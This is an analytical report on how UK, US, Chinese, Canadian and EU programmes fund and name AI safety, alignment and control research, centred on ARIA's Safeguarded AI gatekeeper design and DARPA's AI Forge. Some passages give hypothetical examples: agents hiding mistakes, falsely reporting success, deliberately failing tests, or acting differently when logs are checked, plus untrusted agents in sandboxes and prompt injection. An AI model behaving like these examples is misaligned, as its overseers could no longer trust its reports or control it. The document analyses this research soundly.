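ARIA's scopes are also nested. The *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), from a sister programme, says that the call derives from a programme thesis, which derives from an "opportunity space", ARIA's name for a broad area of interest. Directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) says that the short terms push them to cut projects that aren't working.

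### The original design

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, wrote the first thesis for Safeguarded AI in early 2024. Companies test a model by asking it a finite set of questions or having experts try to make it misbehave, and they release it if they find few problems. Dalrymple's concern was that these tests give little evidence about how the model will respond to prompts nobody tried. He wanted a guarantee that would hold across every plausible situation, a standard ARIA compared to what people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

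His proposal was a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. ARIA's thesis describes four main ingredients:

1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the part of the world that the system will affect.
2. They write a formal specification of which outcomes are acceptable.
3. A powerful AI produces a controller and a proof that the controller meets the specification in that model.
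4. A small program checks the proof, and nobody deploys the controller unless it passes.

The design relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute, no matter who filled it in. Similarly, people could rely on a proof without trusting the AI that found it. They would need to trust only the checker, which is simple enough to verify by hand, and the model and specification, which they could read.

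### A worked example

Suppose an island gets its electricity through an undersea cable, and keeps a 30 MWh battery for evenings, when demand exceeds what the cable can carry. Each afternoon, an AI controller decides how much of the stored energy to sell to the mainland. In the engineers' model, an ordinary evening uses 20 MWh from the battery. Occasionally the peak lasts longer and uses all 30. (The island and its numbers are invented.)

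The thesis gives an example of a specification that would suit this case. In words, it is

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, but would not have been if it did nothing) < 1/10,000.

Here harm means losing power, and doing nothing means leaving the battery full. A storm that brings down the island's power lines would cause a blackout either way, so that blackout doesn't count against the controller.

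If the controller proposes to sell 15 MWh, the lights will go out on an ordinary evening, so no valid proof exists and the checker rejects the sale. If it proposes to sell 10 MWh, the remaining 20 will be enough unless the peak runs long. If the chance of a long peak in the model is 1 in 50,000, which is below the limit, the proof needs only a subtraction and two comparisons, and the checker allows the sale. If the chance were 1 in 5,000, the checker would reject it. It would also reject the sale if the engineers knew only that the chance was between those two figures, because the guarantee has to hold for every possibility they consider plausible.

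This version checks each action as it comes up, which is one of several options in the thesis. It also needs a backup controller, which here sells nothing. Before each action, the system must show that the backup could still keep the island safe afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, which the previous check has already shown to be safe.

The proof applies only to the island in the model. If a data centre opens and ordinary evenings start to use 25 MWh, selling 10 will cause a blackout even though the proof is valid. ARIA planned to compare incoming data with the model to catch such changes, but the first sign of a mismatch may come too late to prevent a blackout.

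### Tools, machine learning and applications

ARIA split the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a different doubt about the design.

| Area | The doubt | Original funding plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Many theory grants, then £14.2m for the software and its interfaces |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification won't be competitive | £18m for a single organisation |
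| Applications | Nobody will use it in practice | Small grants at first, then two to four full teams |

Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives the £14.2 million figure and reports that ARIA would decide after 12 months whether those projects should continue. The theory grants were smaller. One of the larger ones gave £682,000 to a University of Oxford project on the mathematics of probability.

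ARIA's *Funded projects* lists another theory team, at the University of Birmingham, that works on supermartingale certificates. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises over time. Suppose researchers find a risk score that behaves this way, never falls below zero, starts at 1 and would have to reach 10,000 before a disaster could happen. The chance of a disaster is then at most 1 in 10,000, however complicated the system is. Finding such a score can be very hard, so Dalrymple wanted AI to search for it.

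ARIA also funded six teams from law, economics, philosophy and related fields. One team works on AI that follows the law. Another, at the University of Warwick, works on how to combine different people's preferences about safety.

Nine teams began work on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one of them, SAGEflex, which resembles the island example on a national scale. SAGEflex aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries with AI agents that make local decisions. The researchers say that grid operators haven't adopted this kind of AI because it comes without safety guarantees. According to ARIA, another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

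The machine-learning area was the most sensitive. Its researchers would adapt the most capable AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. Dalrymple recognised that a method for building AI that reliably follows any specification would also work for a malicious one, so he wanted this research done in secret, while the tools would be open to everyone.

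### Whether ARIA calls this alignment

ARIA mostly doesn't describe its Safeguarded AI programme as alignment research. In its launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the agency called the work a new pathway for AI safety, and The Next Web (2024) also described it in terms of safety. The 2024 thesis uses "aligned" mainly in an appendix, as the opposite of an accident. It was commentators such as Transformer who compared the programme's £59 million with alignment budgets.

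ARIA does expect people to search for this work as "alignment", though. The search keywords in the code of its *Opportunity seeds* page, which covers smaller grants in the same area, include "ai alignment seed grants uk".

The original gatekeeper was closest to AI control, since it would have limited what a system could do regardless of the system's goals. It would have fitted the question about prevention in the Alignment Project, a fund that ARIA also backs. But many of Safeguarded AI's grants, such as those for the mathematics of probability, are better described as assurance.

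### The problem of specifying what people want

A proof can show that a controller meets its specification, but not that the specification is what people want. Critics of formal approaches to AI safety often consider getting the specification right the hard part, and Dalrymple made answering this objection the aim of the tools area.

On the island, the example specification counts harm to one person as much as harm to everybody, so a risk to a single farmhouse is as bad as a risk to the hospital. Harm that the AI prevents also doesn't count in its favour. A controller that causes a blackout on one evening in 5,000 would fail, even if it prevented 50 times as many. The engineers could write a different rule, but they would have to decide which risks are acceptable, and to whom.

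Part of the programme's reply was to start with easier cases. Dalrymple looked for applications that scientists already understood, that were difficult because they had many components, and that had an existing system as a baseline. Experts would write specifications with AI assistance and review every change, much as programmers review each other's code. He proposed that the people affected should deliberate over disputes about acceptable risk, and that mathematical bargaining methods could help them compromise.

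The programme's answer works best where alignment is least difficult. It is a good answer for electricity grids but much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, which someone might ask for help with both a business plan and a dying parent. Nobody has a model of the world that covers both, let alone a definition of a good outcome.

Nora Ammann, who later took over from Dalrymple, acknowledges in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Doing so matters more as proofs become easier to produce, because more of the remaining risk then lies in the specifications and assumptions.

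### The cancelled £18 million award

In June 2025, ARIA invited applications for the machine-learning grant. The research had to take place in a British non-profit with excellent security and a board whose sole mission was to serve humanity. Companies and universities could set up such a body but could not host the work themselves. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders, conditional on winning the grant. ARIA allowed up to 40 pages on how the organisation would run and up to 10 on the research.

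ARIA stopped the selection around the time applications closed in October. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the grant would fund would soon arrive anyway. He told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose nobody. The chief technology officer asked whether they could stop the selection, and the chief executive agreed to stop it.

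The decision was hard on applicants. ARIA had planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but the call was open to everyone, and any other teams would have prepared theirs at their own expense.

Dalrymple gives a strong reason, which is essentially that public funding should go to work that would not happen without it. But the grant was also meant to create an institution that could be trusted with dangerous technology, and companies were not going to provide that by default.

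ARIA later explained that it changed the applications area because rapid progress had disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might be kept from general release. In 2025 it still imagined a secure facility that would contain powerful AI and release only narrow, proven products. Such a facility is much less useful when anyone can get comparable AI elsewhere.

### The new director and the May 2026 thesis

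Ammann had worked on the programme from the start. She replaced Dalrymple as director in spring 2026, and he became a technical adviser. ARIA's current programme page still carries the announcement of her appointment but no longer lists her or any other director on the team, and it gives no explanation.

In the new thesis, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million had moved to the tools area and gave a second reason for the change of direction: ARIA no longer expected a timely international consensus that people should use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

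Dalrymple's most ambitious argument depended on such a consensus. In an appendix to the first thesis, he modelled two competitors who each choose whether to use advanced AI only with safety guarantees. He assumed that the chance of an accident was 50% without guarantees and 0.6% with them, and that guarantees would sacrifice most of AI's economic value for ten years. The table gives the expected value for one competitor, where an accident is worth 0 and winning the race without one is worth 1.

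| | The other uses guarantees | The other doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses guarantees | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Doesn't | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each competitor does best by copying the other. If both use guarantees, neither has a reason to stop, but if neither does, whoever adopts them first loses out. A working demonstration could help move everyone from the bad outcome to the good one, but only if each competitor expected the others to move too. The values depend heavily on guesses, such as the 50%, but they still show why ARIA might change its plans after losing confidence in an agreement, even if the technology was going well.

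The new thesis starts from a different problem: AI agents write software faster than people can check it. ARIA now wants AI to produce proofs along with the software, to make society harder to attack or disrupt. It kept the world models, specifications and checkers, but now uses them mainly to check software, hardware and other things that AI helps to make, and only sometimes to check an AI system's own decisions.

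### The cybersecurity call

On 20 May 2026, ARIA opened a £20 million call for proofs of software security. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build secure software and prove its key properties. An independent "red team" would try to break the results. The teams would work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for attacks and one for choosing the next target.

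The economic argument is that AI could make verifying software far cheaper. Researchers spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, or fewer than two lines per person per working day. In a 2025 benchmark, ordinary language models wrote verified code for between 27% and 82% of tasks, depending on the programming language. AI was also finding old flaws in widely used software, so attackers were getting faster too.

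ARIA acknowledged in the call that specifications may be incomplete and that threat models may leave out real attacks. If a blue team proves that a firewall blocks every message from an unapproved address, an attacker who takes over an approved computer can still get in, even though the proof remains true. A red team can find some of these gaps, but a week of failed attacks is the same kind of evidence that Dalrymple criticised in 2024.

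ARIA chose eight projects and gave them £22 million, slightly more than it had advertised. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has kept the call open for more blue teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect listed a further deadline of 31 October.

The existing applications teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. But it cancelled the larger second phase, in which some teams might have put their systems to use.

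### Trust Everything, Everywhere

In mid-2026, Safeguarded AI still belonged to an opportunity space called "Mathematics for Safe AI". ARIA has since moved it to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", which is about helping "humans and machines thrive together". The move itself didn't change any project. Researchers could tell both the method and the goal from the old name, whereas almost any work on security, institutions or AI could come under the new one. Anyone who wants to know what ARIA will fund must now read the thesis and the call.

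The same space contains ARIA's Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50 million for AI agents that coordinate securely on people's behalf. It offers money for open-source tools, such as agents that can negotiate, and for fundamental research on subjects including formal AI security. If two companies' agents negotiate a delivery contract, for example, each company needs to know that the other's agent has the authority to sign and can't trick its own agent into revealing secrets.

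ARIA is also a partner in a fund for research on the safety of many interacting agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the fund in June, with up to $10 million from Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, supported by Google.org. The announcement doesn't give ARIA's share. The fund covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of networks of agents, the security of the systems that connect them, and ways to oversee and control them.

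The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* argues that making individual models safe and aligned isn't enough. For example, trading agents could each do exactly what their owners intend and still cause a market crash together. Research on preventing such a crash is clearly AI safety, but it might not count as alignment if alignment is defined in terms of one system and its user's intentions.

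### Drift or sound adjustment

Whether Safeguarded AI drifted depends on which of its original purposes one considers most important. Dalrymple wanted to reduce the risk from advanced AI, and the 2024 thesis already included making society more resilient to "rogue AIs". A verified firewall serves that purpose because it should stop misaligned agents as well as human hackers. ARIA also explained the changes publicly and kept the old thesis available, so it is unlikely that the agency was quietly using the old name for new work.

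But the programme's more distinctive purpose was to show that people could use a powerful AI system safely without trusting it. ARIA has largely given up on demonstrating this in the physical world. It has redirected about £40 million, two-thirds of the budget, to tools and cybersecurity, assuming the money for the two doesn't overlap.

The new plan also depends more on alignment research done elsewhere. AI will help write the specifications as well as the proofs, and a misaligned system could leave a subtle gap in a specification. ARIA says in the cybersecurity call that using AI for speed doesn't require trusting it, because a checker can verify any proof, but that reasoning covers only the proofs. Ammann accepts in the thesis that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and ARIA plans to monitor whether alignment methods keep working as models improve.

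Another drawback is that the tools may make AI more capable. Dalrymple hopes that leading AI companies will use them to train models in formal reasoning, and thinks this would benefit both sides, since better models would make the tools more useful. He may be right, particularly because a strict checker is harder for a model to cheat than ordinary software tests. But in 2024 he wanted to keep the machine-learning research secret, partly because of the risk of misuse, and companies will now decide how to use the resulting skills.

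Dropping the £18 million grant was probably right, because the case for it depended on abilities that were about to become widely available. Moving some money into cybersecurity was also sensible, given how quickly AI was changing the threat. The weakest decision was to cancel the whole second phase of physical applications. Grid operators still needed guarantees, and faster AI progress arguably made that need more urgent. ARIA could have kept one such project, at roughly the cost of a single blue team, and used it to test whether the original idea works outside software.

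## How United States programmes name the same research

Whereas ARIA named Safeguarded AI after a proposed solution, American agencies have mostly named technical problems. They have sought research much like the Alignment Project's without using "alignment" as a heading. The AI Action Plan and the programme that followed it, AI Forge, both take this approach, and NSF took a similar one in 2023 with partial funding from a charity.

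### What the Action Plan recommended

The plan has a short section called "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Its argument, in the copy archived by AGORA, is that technologists often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, and so hard to rely on in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. The section makes three recommendations:

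1. DARPA should lead a technology programme on AI interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with US CAISI and NSF.
2. The government should make fundamental advances in the same subjects a priority in its next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal research spending.
3. Three departments (defence, energy and homeland security) should join US CAISI, NSF and academic partners in coordinating the hackathon to test AI systems.

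The plan uses the word "alignment" three times, but never for research on making AI do what people intend. One use is in the passage on Chinese Communist Party talking points. The other two refer to matching workforce spending to employers' needs and to getting allies to adopt American export controls.

Predictability, the plan's main concern, is also different from alignment. If a coding agent always hides its mistakes, its operators can predict that behaviour but still can't trust its reports. Just before this section, the plan recommends that the same strategic plan prioritise new approaches that "advance the capabilities of AI". An agency could therefore follow the plan's research priorities closely and still spend most of its money on making AI more powerful.

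### Recommendations without money

The White House wrote in the plan's introduction that the objective was to "articulate policy recommendations". Congress decides how much American agencies can spend, and the plan names no sum for any of the three recommendations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven key features of Trump’s AI plan* describes this part of the plan as a call for "major investment", which is a fair description of its ambition but not of any budget. Within a week, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, noted that the plan gave no timelines and did not make clear whether there would be new funding.

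Six months later, lawmakers were still working out their role. In January, the House Science Committee (2026) held a hearing with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and a signatory of the plan, to ask how Congress could support the plan and which bills would complement it.

DARPA and NSF had begun to act on the first recommendation, and held the AI Forge workshop with AI companies that same month. A plan without its own funding can still change how agencies spend their existing budgets, and NSF alone invests more than $700 million a year in AI. In a request for information to universities, DARPA described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, though the first cycle later capped them at $1.5 million. Funding one project at the cap for each of the programme's 15 challenges would cost $22.5 million per cycle, slightly more than the Alignment Project had at launch, but the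 actual cost could be much lower.

It is also possible that little of this money has reached researchers. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* listed the first cycle as closed in August 2026. Late that month, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Universities have to negotiate contracts after they win, so some may have won by then without having started work. In late November the programme's website described a second cycle but still listed its schedule as coming "on October 23rd", so either the cycle was late or the page was out of date.

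The Action Plan itself therefore funded no alignment research under any name. AI Forge can fund some, but not under a heading called alignment.

### Alignment under the heading of control

DARPA used the name "AI control" for much the same combination of alignment and control research that the UK's Alignment Project funds.

One challenge under that heading, on "verifiable steerability", is alignment research in the narrow sense. DARPA describes many AI failures as failures of intent, and gives two causes. In goal misspecification, the training objective doesn't capture what people wanted. For example, if developers reward a coding agent whenever it reports success, it may learn to report success even when it has deleted the wrong file. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent behaves well during training but has learned something that fails in new situations, such as reporting deletions only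 when someone checks the logs. DARPA wants researchers to change the model itself because it considers restrictions added around a model brittle.

Another challenge, on secure sandboxing, is control research in the British sense. A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can reach. DARPA asks researchers to assume the agent inside may not be trustworthy, since its learned goals may differ from its operator's. Checking every action beforehand would be too slow, so the suggested designs require prior approval only for risky actions and check others afterwards or by sampling.

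Researchers who study why agents hide mistakes could apply to either programme, as could those who build sandboxes. But from the titles alone, a researcher would probably expect the two programmes to fund different things.

The programmes differ more in purpose. UK AISI wants to reduce risks from misaligned systems, whereas DARPA and NSF mainly want AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies can use. In NSF's launch announcement, assistant director Erwin Gianchandani said AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". This difference doesn't affect much of the research, because a military commander and a safety researcher would both want an agent that stops to ask when it is unsure, but it matters when safety and usefulness conflict. For example, one robustness challenge concerns systems that keep learning while in use, which an enemy could gradually corrupt. DARPA holds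 that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, so a team that wanted to show the opposite would be arguing against the premise of the call.

### Who can apply to AI Forge

Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge, with a letter of endorsement from its administration. If a university submits several, reviewers consider only the first that meets the rules. With 129 participating universities, they would read at most 129 abstracts of five pages each, compared with more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project. Universities therefore do most of the selection, as they would under UKRI's planned limits.

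The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. Others working in the United States can join, but foreign participants need approval before the pitch. National laboratories can't take part, and a non-profit such as LawZero or Arcadia Impact couldn't lead a project.

Projects last 12 months and end with a demonstration to the Governing Council. The programme expects teams to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, which should help any AI company that wants to use it. Computing costs don't count towards the $1.5 million cap. These terms suit teams that build tools and want to test them on large models, but are a poor fit for mathematicians.

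The programme's request to universities also appeared on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers read, in the post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. The post summarises control as "Ensuring reliable performance", which could describe almost any software project.

### Changes in the American vocabulary

The headings changed within six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine topics for the second cycle, instead of the original 15, and adds a fourth heading, "AI Assurance". The problem of checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise has moved from interpretability to assurance. A similar problem, how to gather evidence that a system is fit for a mission, has moved there from control. Control has gained a topic on AI systems that carry out research and development by themselves.

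The new arrangement is arguably more logical, since checking a result doesn't require understanding the model that produced it. But moving a topic accounts for part of the fall in interpretability spending between the two cycles.

NSF's *Super Intelligence* states that the agency is also adopting that term in place of "AI" in its communications, under an executive order of 29 September 2026. On the AI Forge website, US CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

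The bigger problem for funding is that alignment researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. A future call for work on "control of super intelligence" could refer to such systems or to ordinary software, such as a program that sorts an agency's mail. There is little sign of confusion so far. AI Forge's headings still use "AI", and NSF's link for finding funding in "SI" still runs a search for "artificial intelligence".

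### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF had funded safety research under a technical name before. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023) offered $20 million over two years for research on systems that use machine learning, such as self-driving cars and medical software. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. As part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, equal to a quarter of the advertised total.

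The call doesn't use "alignment" as a category, but it describes misalignment. Its list of silent failures includes systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". It also mentions reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find unexpected behaviour, which is interpretability research.

NSF was stricter than UK AISI about what applicants had to show. Each proposal had to state in plain English what safety meant for the system in question, list assumptions about its surroundings, and explain how the team would test whether the system was safe. For a warehouse robot, safety might mean never coming within a metre of a person, assuming that its cameras work and nobody runs at it. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of four required sections.

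NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures. Ren and colleagues later applied a similar test to safety benchmarks. The exclusion would probably have ruled out a project whose only result was a faster optimiser.

The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Judging by NSF's summaries, most projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A Princeton team planned to monitor robots and intervene when they became unsafe. A University of Virginia team planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic scenarios and fix whatever failed.

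Two projects clearly involve generative AI. Harvard researchers would develop methods for deploying systems like ChatGPT with theoretical assurances that they won't stray from their intended behaviour in the near or long term. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois would assess and enforce safety constraints on AI that generates sequences, partly to "align AI systems with human values", and theirs is the only summary that uses the word "align".

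All 11 projects seem to fit NSF's scope, but only about two fit Open Philanthropy's purpose well. At the average award of about $1 million, those two would have received about $2 million, less than half of Open Philanthropy's $5 million. This rough estimate covers only the first round and may be too low. Language models also learn by reinforcement, so better safety guarantees for that method could apply to them, and a monitor that stops a robot has something in common with one that stops an AI agent. When NSF published the call in February 2023, ChatGPT had been out for only three months, and many university researchers on AI safety worked on machines that could crash into things.

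The charity could observe the review process and read anonymous reviews, but NSF made every decision, and the charity's employees couldn't take part in any proposal. These rules protected the grants from a donor's influence much better than the Alignment Project's rules, which let some backers score applications by their own criteria. But they also meant that the donor's purpose affected selection only through the text of the call, which didn't distinguish between a delivery robot and an AI system that might deceive its developers. NSF has since archived the programme.

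### Naming components or the goal

Reviewers can usually judge a component, such as resistance to malicious inputs, more easily than a goal, such as alignment. A team can measure resistance by attacking the model before and after its changes and counting the successful attacks, but there is no agreed test for whether a model is aligned. Component names also attract engineers who have worked on robustness for decades and might not think of themselves as alignment researchers.

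The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme has the corresponding weakness. A reviewer can check that a proposal defines safety precisely without considering whether the result would matter for advanced AI. Two reviewers might both approve a method for keeping a drone away from power lines, but their agreement wouldn't show that the method is relevant to an AI agent that lies. Funders who name components of alignment research get more reliable judgements, but those judgements are less relevant to what the funders care about.

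Component names such as "control" and "robustness" are less easily confused with terms from other fields than "alignment", which also has genetic and political uses, but they can still be ambiguous. In engineering, "control" has long meant steering a machine by feedback, as an autopilot does, so a team using machine learning to improve a drone's autopilot could accurately say that it works on AI control. "Robustness" changed meaning between two NSF-backed programmes. In 2023, NSF listed it as a kind of safety but excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. In 2026, with DARPA, it made such defence one of three headings. Research on how hidden instructions on a web page can hijack an AI agent would have been ineligible for the 2023 programme but central to the 2026 one.

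Naming components also scatters related work across many programme names. DARPA's CLARA programme, which took proposals until April 2026, is for "high-assurance" AI that combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists planning military action, medical decisions and supply chains as example applications. Some of this work could overlap with Safeguarded AI, but a researcher looking for American funding for assurance would have to know about CLARA, AI Forge's new heading and any successor to the NSF programme.

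### Three disciplines under the American headings

The table compares research that the Alignment Project invites with the 15 challenges in AI Forge's first cycle to show what components leave out.

| Discipline and example | Closest AI Forge challenge | What has no clear place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity theory: a proof about debate between AI systems | Interpretability: evaluating AI for scientific discovery | A theorem that a team can't demonstrate within a year |
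| Economics and game theory: rules for agents that hide their abilities | Control: tests that predict how agents will behave | How to combine the preferences of people who disagree |
| Cognitive science: mistakes by the people who rate models | Control: objectives that misstate what people want | Whether the raters represent the people affected |

The complexity theorist's work fits better than the headings "interpretability, control and robustness" suggest. The headings don't mention overseeing systems more capable than people, but DARPA asks in the text how to evaluate AI systems for science "even when they surpass human expertise", and its suggestions include scalable oversight and ways to test whether an automated judge is reliable. A debate protocol could be one such judge. The theorist would have to look for this under interpretability, though, and turn the proof into a demonstration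 the Governing Council could watch. Showing that a particular protocol works without giving one debater extra computing power would be valuable, but hard to demonstrate unless the team also built and ran a version.

The economist has at least two options at DARPA. The agency wants evaluations that capable agents can't game, which is close to Bergemann and colleagues' problem of a strong model that fails a test on purpose. It also wants incentives that resist manipulation in groups of agents where an enemy may have taken over some of the members. In both cases the economist would have to start from a military problem and would probably need an engineer to build the demonstration.

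The cognitive scientist could argue that mistakes by human raters are a cause of goal misspecification, since a model learns to sound confident if raters reward confident answers. AI Forge also invites work on combining uncertain human and AI judgements, so a study of when to trust confident raters would be eligible if it dealt with, for example, chemists judging an AI's hypotheses. A general study of how raters' habits shape a chatbot's character would be harder to match to a programme.

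DARPA described the problem of overseeing very capable systems under headings that don't name it, so the common fear that component labels will leave this problem out is mostly wrong in this case. DARPA included no challenge about whose intentions should count, and it writes mainly of "operator intent", as if there were one operator with one intention.

Suppose an AI agent manages fuel at an army base. The supply officer who operates it wants every request filled within an hour, while the base commander wants a reserve kept for ambulances. An AI Forge project could teach the agent to notice the conflict and stop to ask, but no challenge covers whose answer it should follow. An army can settle this by rank, but a company whose assistant has millions of users can't, nor can a hospital where a patient, a relative and a doctor each want something different.

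The Alignment Project's two scope questions concern danger to collective security, so they don't address this directly either. But because the programme invited whole disciplines to say how they could help, it could include Duchi's team and its project on human preferences. Under AI Forge, the same team would first have to choose an operator.

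## Different kinds of work funded under the word alignment

Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, does deal with whose judgement an AI system should follow. DARPA announced it four years before AI Forge and uses the word "alignment" throughout, but the research has little connection to most of what the UK funds under that name. Canada, China and the EU use the word in still other ways.

### Matching a trusted expert

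DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes a programme that aims to "quantify the alignment of algorithms with trusted human decision-makers". The main test case is battlefield triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are too few medics or supplies for everyone. Two experienced medics may disagree about a hard case, and nobody can prove either wrong. Most AI tests don't work here because they compare a system's answers with agreed correct ones.

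DARPA took its solution from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers check whether a computer's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), proposes a similar comparison between decision-makers, in which researchers give experts a series of hard scenarios and use their choices to estimate traits such as willingness to take risks. They then give an algorithm the same scenarios and compare its traits with the experts'. The result is an alignment score, notionally from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (fully aligned).

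Suppose half of the experts score about 2 out of 10 for risk-taking and the other half score about 8. An algorithm that scores 5 matches the average exactly but doesn't resemble any of the experts. DARPA's method can detect this because it uses the whole distribution of traits, but it can't determine which half the algorithm should copy. DARPA (2025) wrote, "We need to understand what to align to," when answering questions about a follow-up call for small companies.

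DARPA planned a blind test of whether people trust an algorithm more when it has a higher score. Triage professionals would see decisions made by a person, by an algorithm matched to human traits, and by an algorithm without information about those traits, then choose which of the three they would let decide for them. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the programme's manager, Turek (2024), defines trust as this willingness to delegate and contrasts it with technical measures such as error rates. One weakness is that people may prefer an algorithm that shares their mistakes. If medics tend to treat the loudest patients first, an algorithm that does the same could score well and win their trust.

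DARPA (2023) chose two teams to measure human traits and two others, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research, to build the algorithms. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) illustrates this kind of alignment with a dataset of scenarios. Each scenario offers choices that show a high or low level of a trait, such as risk aversion, and the correct choice depends on which level the model is asked to show. The same model should therefore answer differently when asked to be cautious than when asked to be bold.

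The results of this kind of research can be uncomfortable. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The standard model chooses to treat the thief first. When researchers prompt it to consider "moral desert", or what people deserve, it chooses the other person, citing their greater "moral merit". The second answer is the aligned one if the model is being aligned to an expert who thinks that way.

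DARPA's In the Moment program has funded work beyond the battlefield, including *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025). Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) reports that the program's second phase extends the work to cybersecurity. DARPA had planned to focus that phase on mass-casualty disasters.

In the Moment differs most sharply from the UK fund on oversight. DARPA wanted algorithms that could take on "human-off-the-loop" decisions, meaning that nobody approves each one, whereas UK AISI counts human oversight as part of alignment. If In the Moment succeeds, medics will hand over decisions they used to make themselves, which UK AISI could regard as a warning sign. An alignment researcher in Britain would also want to know whether the algorithm behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which the alignment score doesn't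 measure. DARPA did consider the risks. It paid a separate team to work on law, ethics and policy, and it wanted trust to be "appropriate".

### Human values in China, Canada and Europe

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) used "alignment" in a small call on generative AI in January 2024. The guide for applicants, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, lists the alignment of large models with values and safety as one of six research directions. NSFC asked for techniques that fit "human value preferences" (人类价值观偏好), work in new situations and resist attacks. It planned to fund six projects at 500,000 yuan each, about £55,000, for one year. If it funded one project in each direction, the alignment project received slightly more than the smallest grant the UK's Alignment Project offers.

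The Chinese direction is broader than the British meaning because it includes matching and surpassing reasoning ability, presumably that of people, which is closer to making AI more capable. It is also narrower, because NSFC put instruction-following under a different direction, on automatic evaluation, whereas many British definitions treat doing what people ask as the core of alignment.

NSFC's description of this direction doesn't mention state values, although a reader of the US AI Action Plan could easily assume that Chinese alignment grants pay for models that repeat Communist Party talking points. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a company could use the same training methods to comply. Methods for instilling values mostly work whatever the values are, so readers can tell little from a grant's title about whose values a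 model will end up with.

Democracies also describe alignment in national terms. When CIFAR, which runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, announced its first ten grants, the programme's directors hoped for AI "aligned with Canadian values of transparency and safety" (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). ELSA, a European network on safe AI, aims to promote "foundational European values", according to CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research. Few people would object to transparency, but a government that disliked Canada's idea of it could also describe its own preferences as national values.

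Canada's next call, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), was more specific. It describes the goal as alignment with "human values and norms, social institutions, and long-term societal goals". Each project could receive up to C$70,000 a year for two years, and its leader had to come from the social sciences or humanities. Among other questions, CIFAR asked what value alignment means in different cultures and how developers could put it into practice.

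CIFAR funded eight projects, according to *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026). One, led by the economist Clemens Possnig, is about "democratic alignment", or letting communities steer how a model behaves. It will use methods such as quadratic voting, in which the cost in credits is the square of the number of votes, so two votes cost four credits and three cost nine. Suppose a school asks 100 parents whether its homework assistant should give full answers or only hints. Sixty mildly prefer full answers and buy one vote each. The other 40 strongly prefer hints and buy three each, so hints win by 120 votes to 60, whereas full answers would have won an ordinary ballot by 60 to 40.

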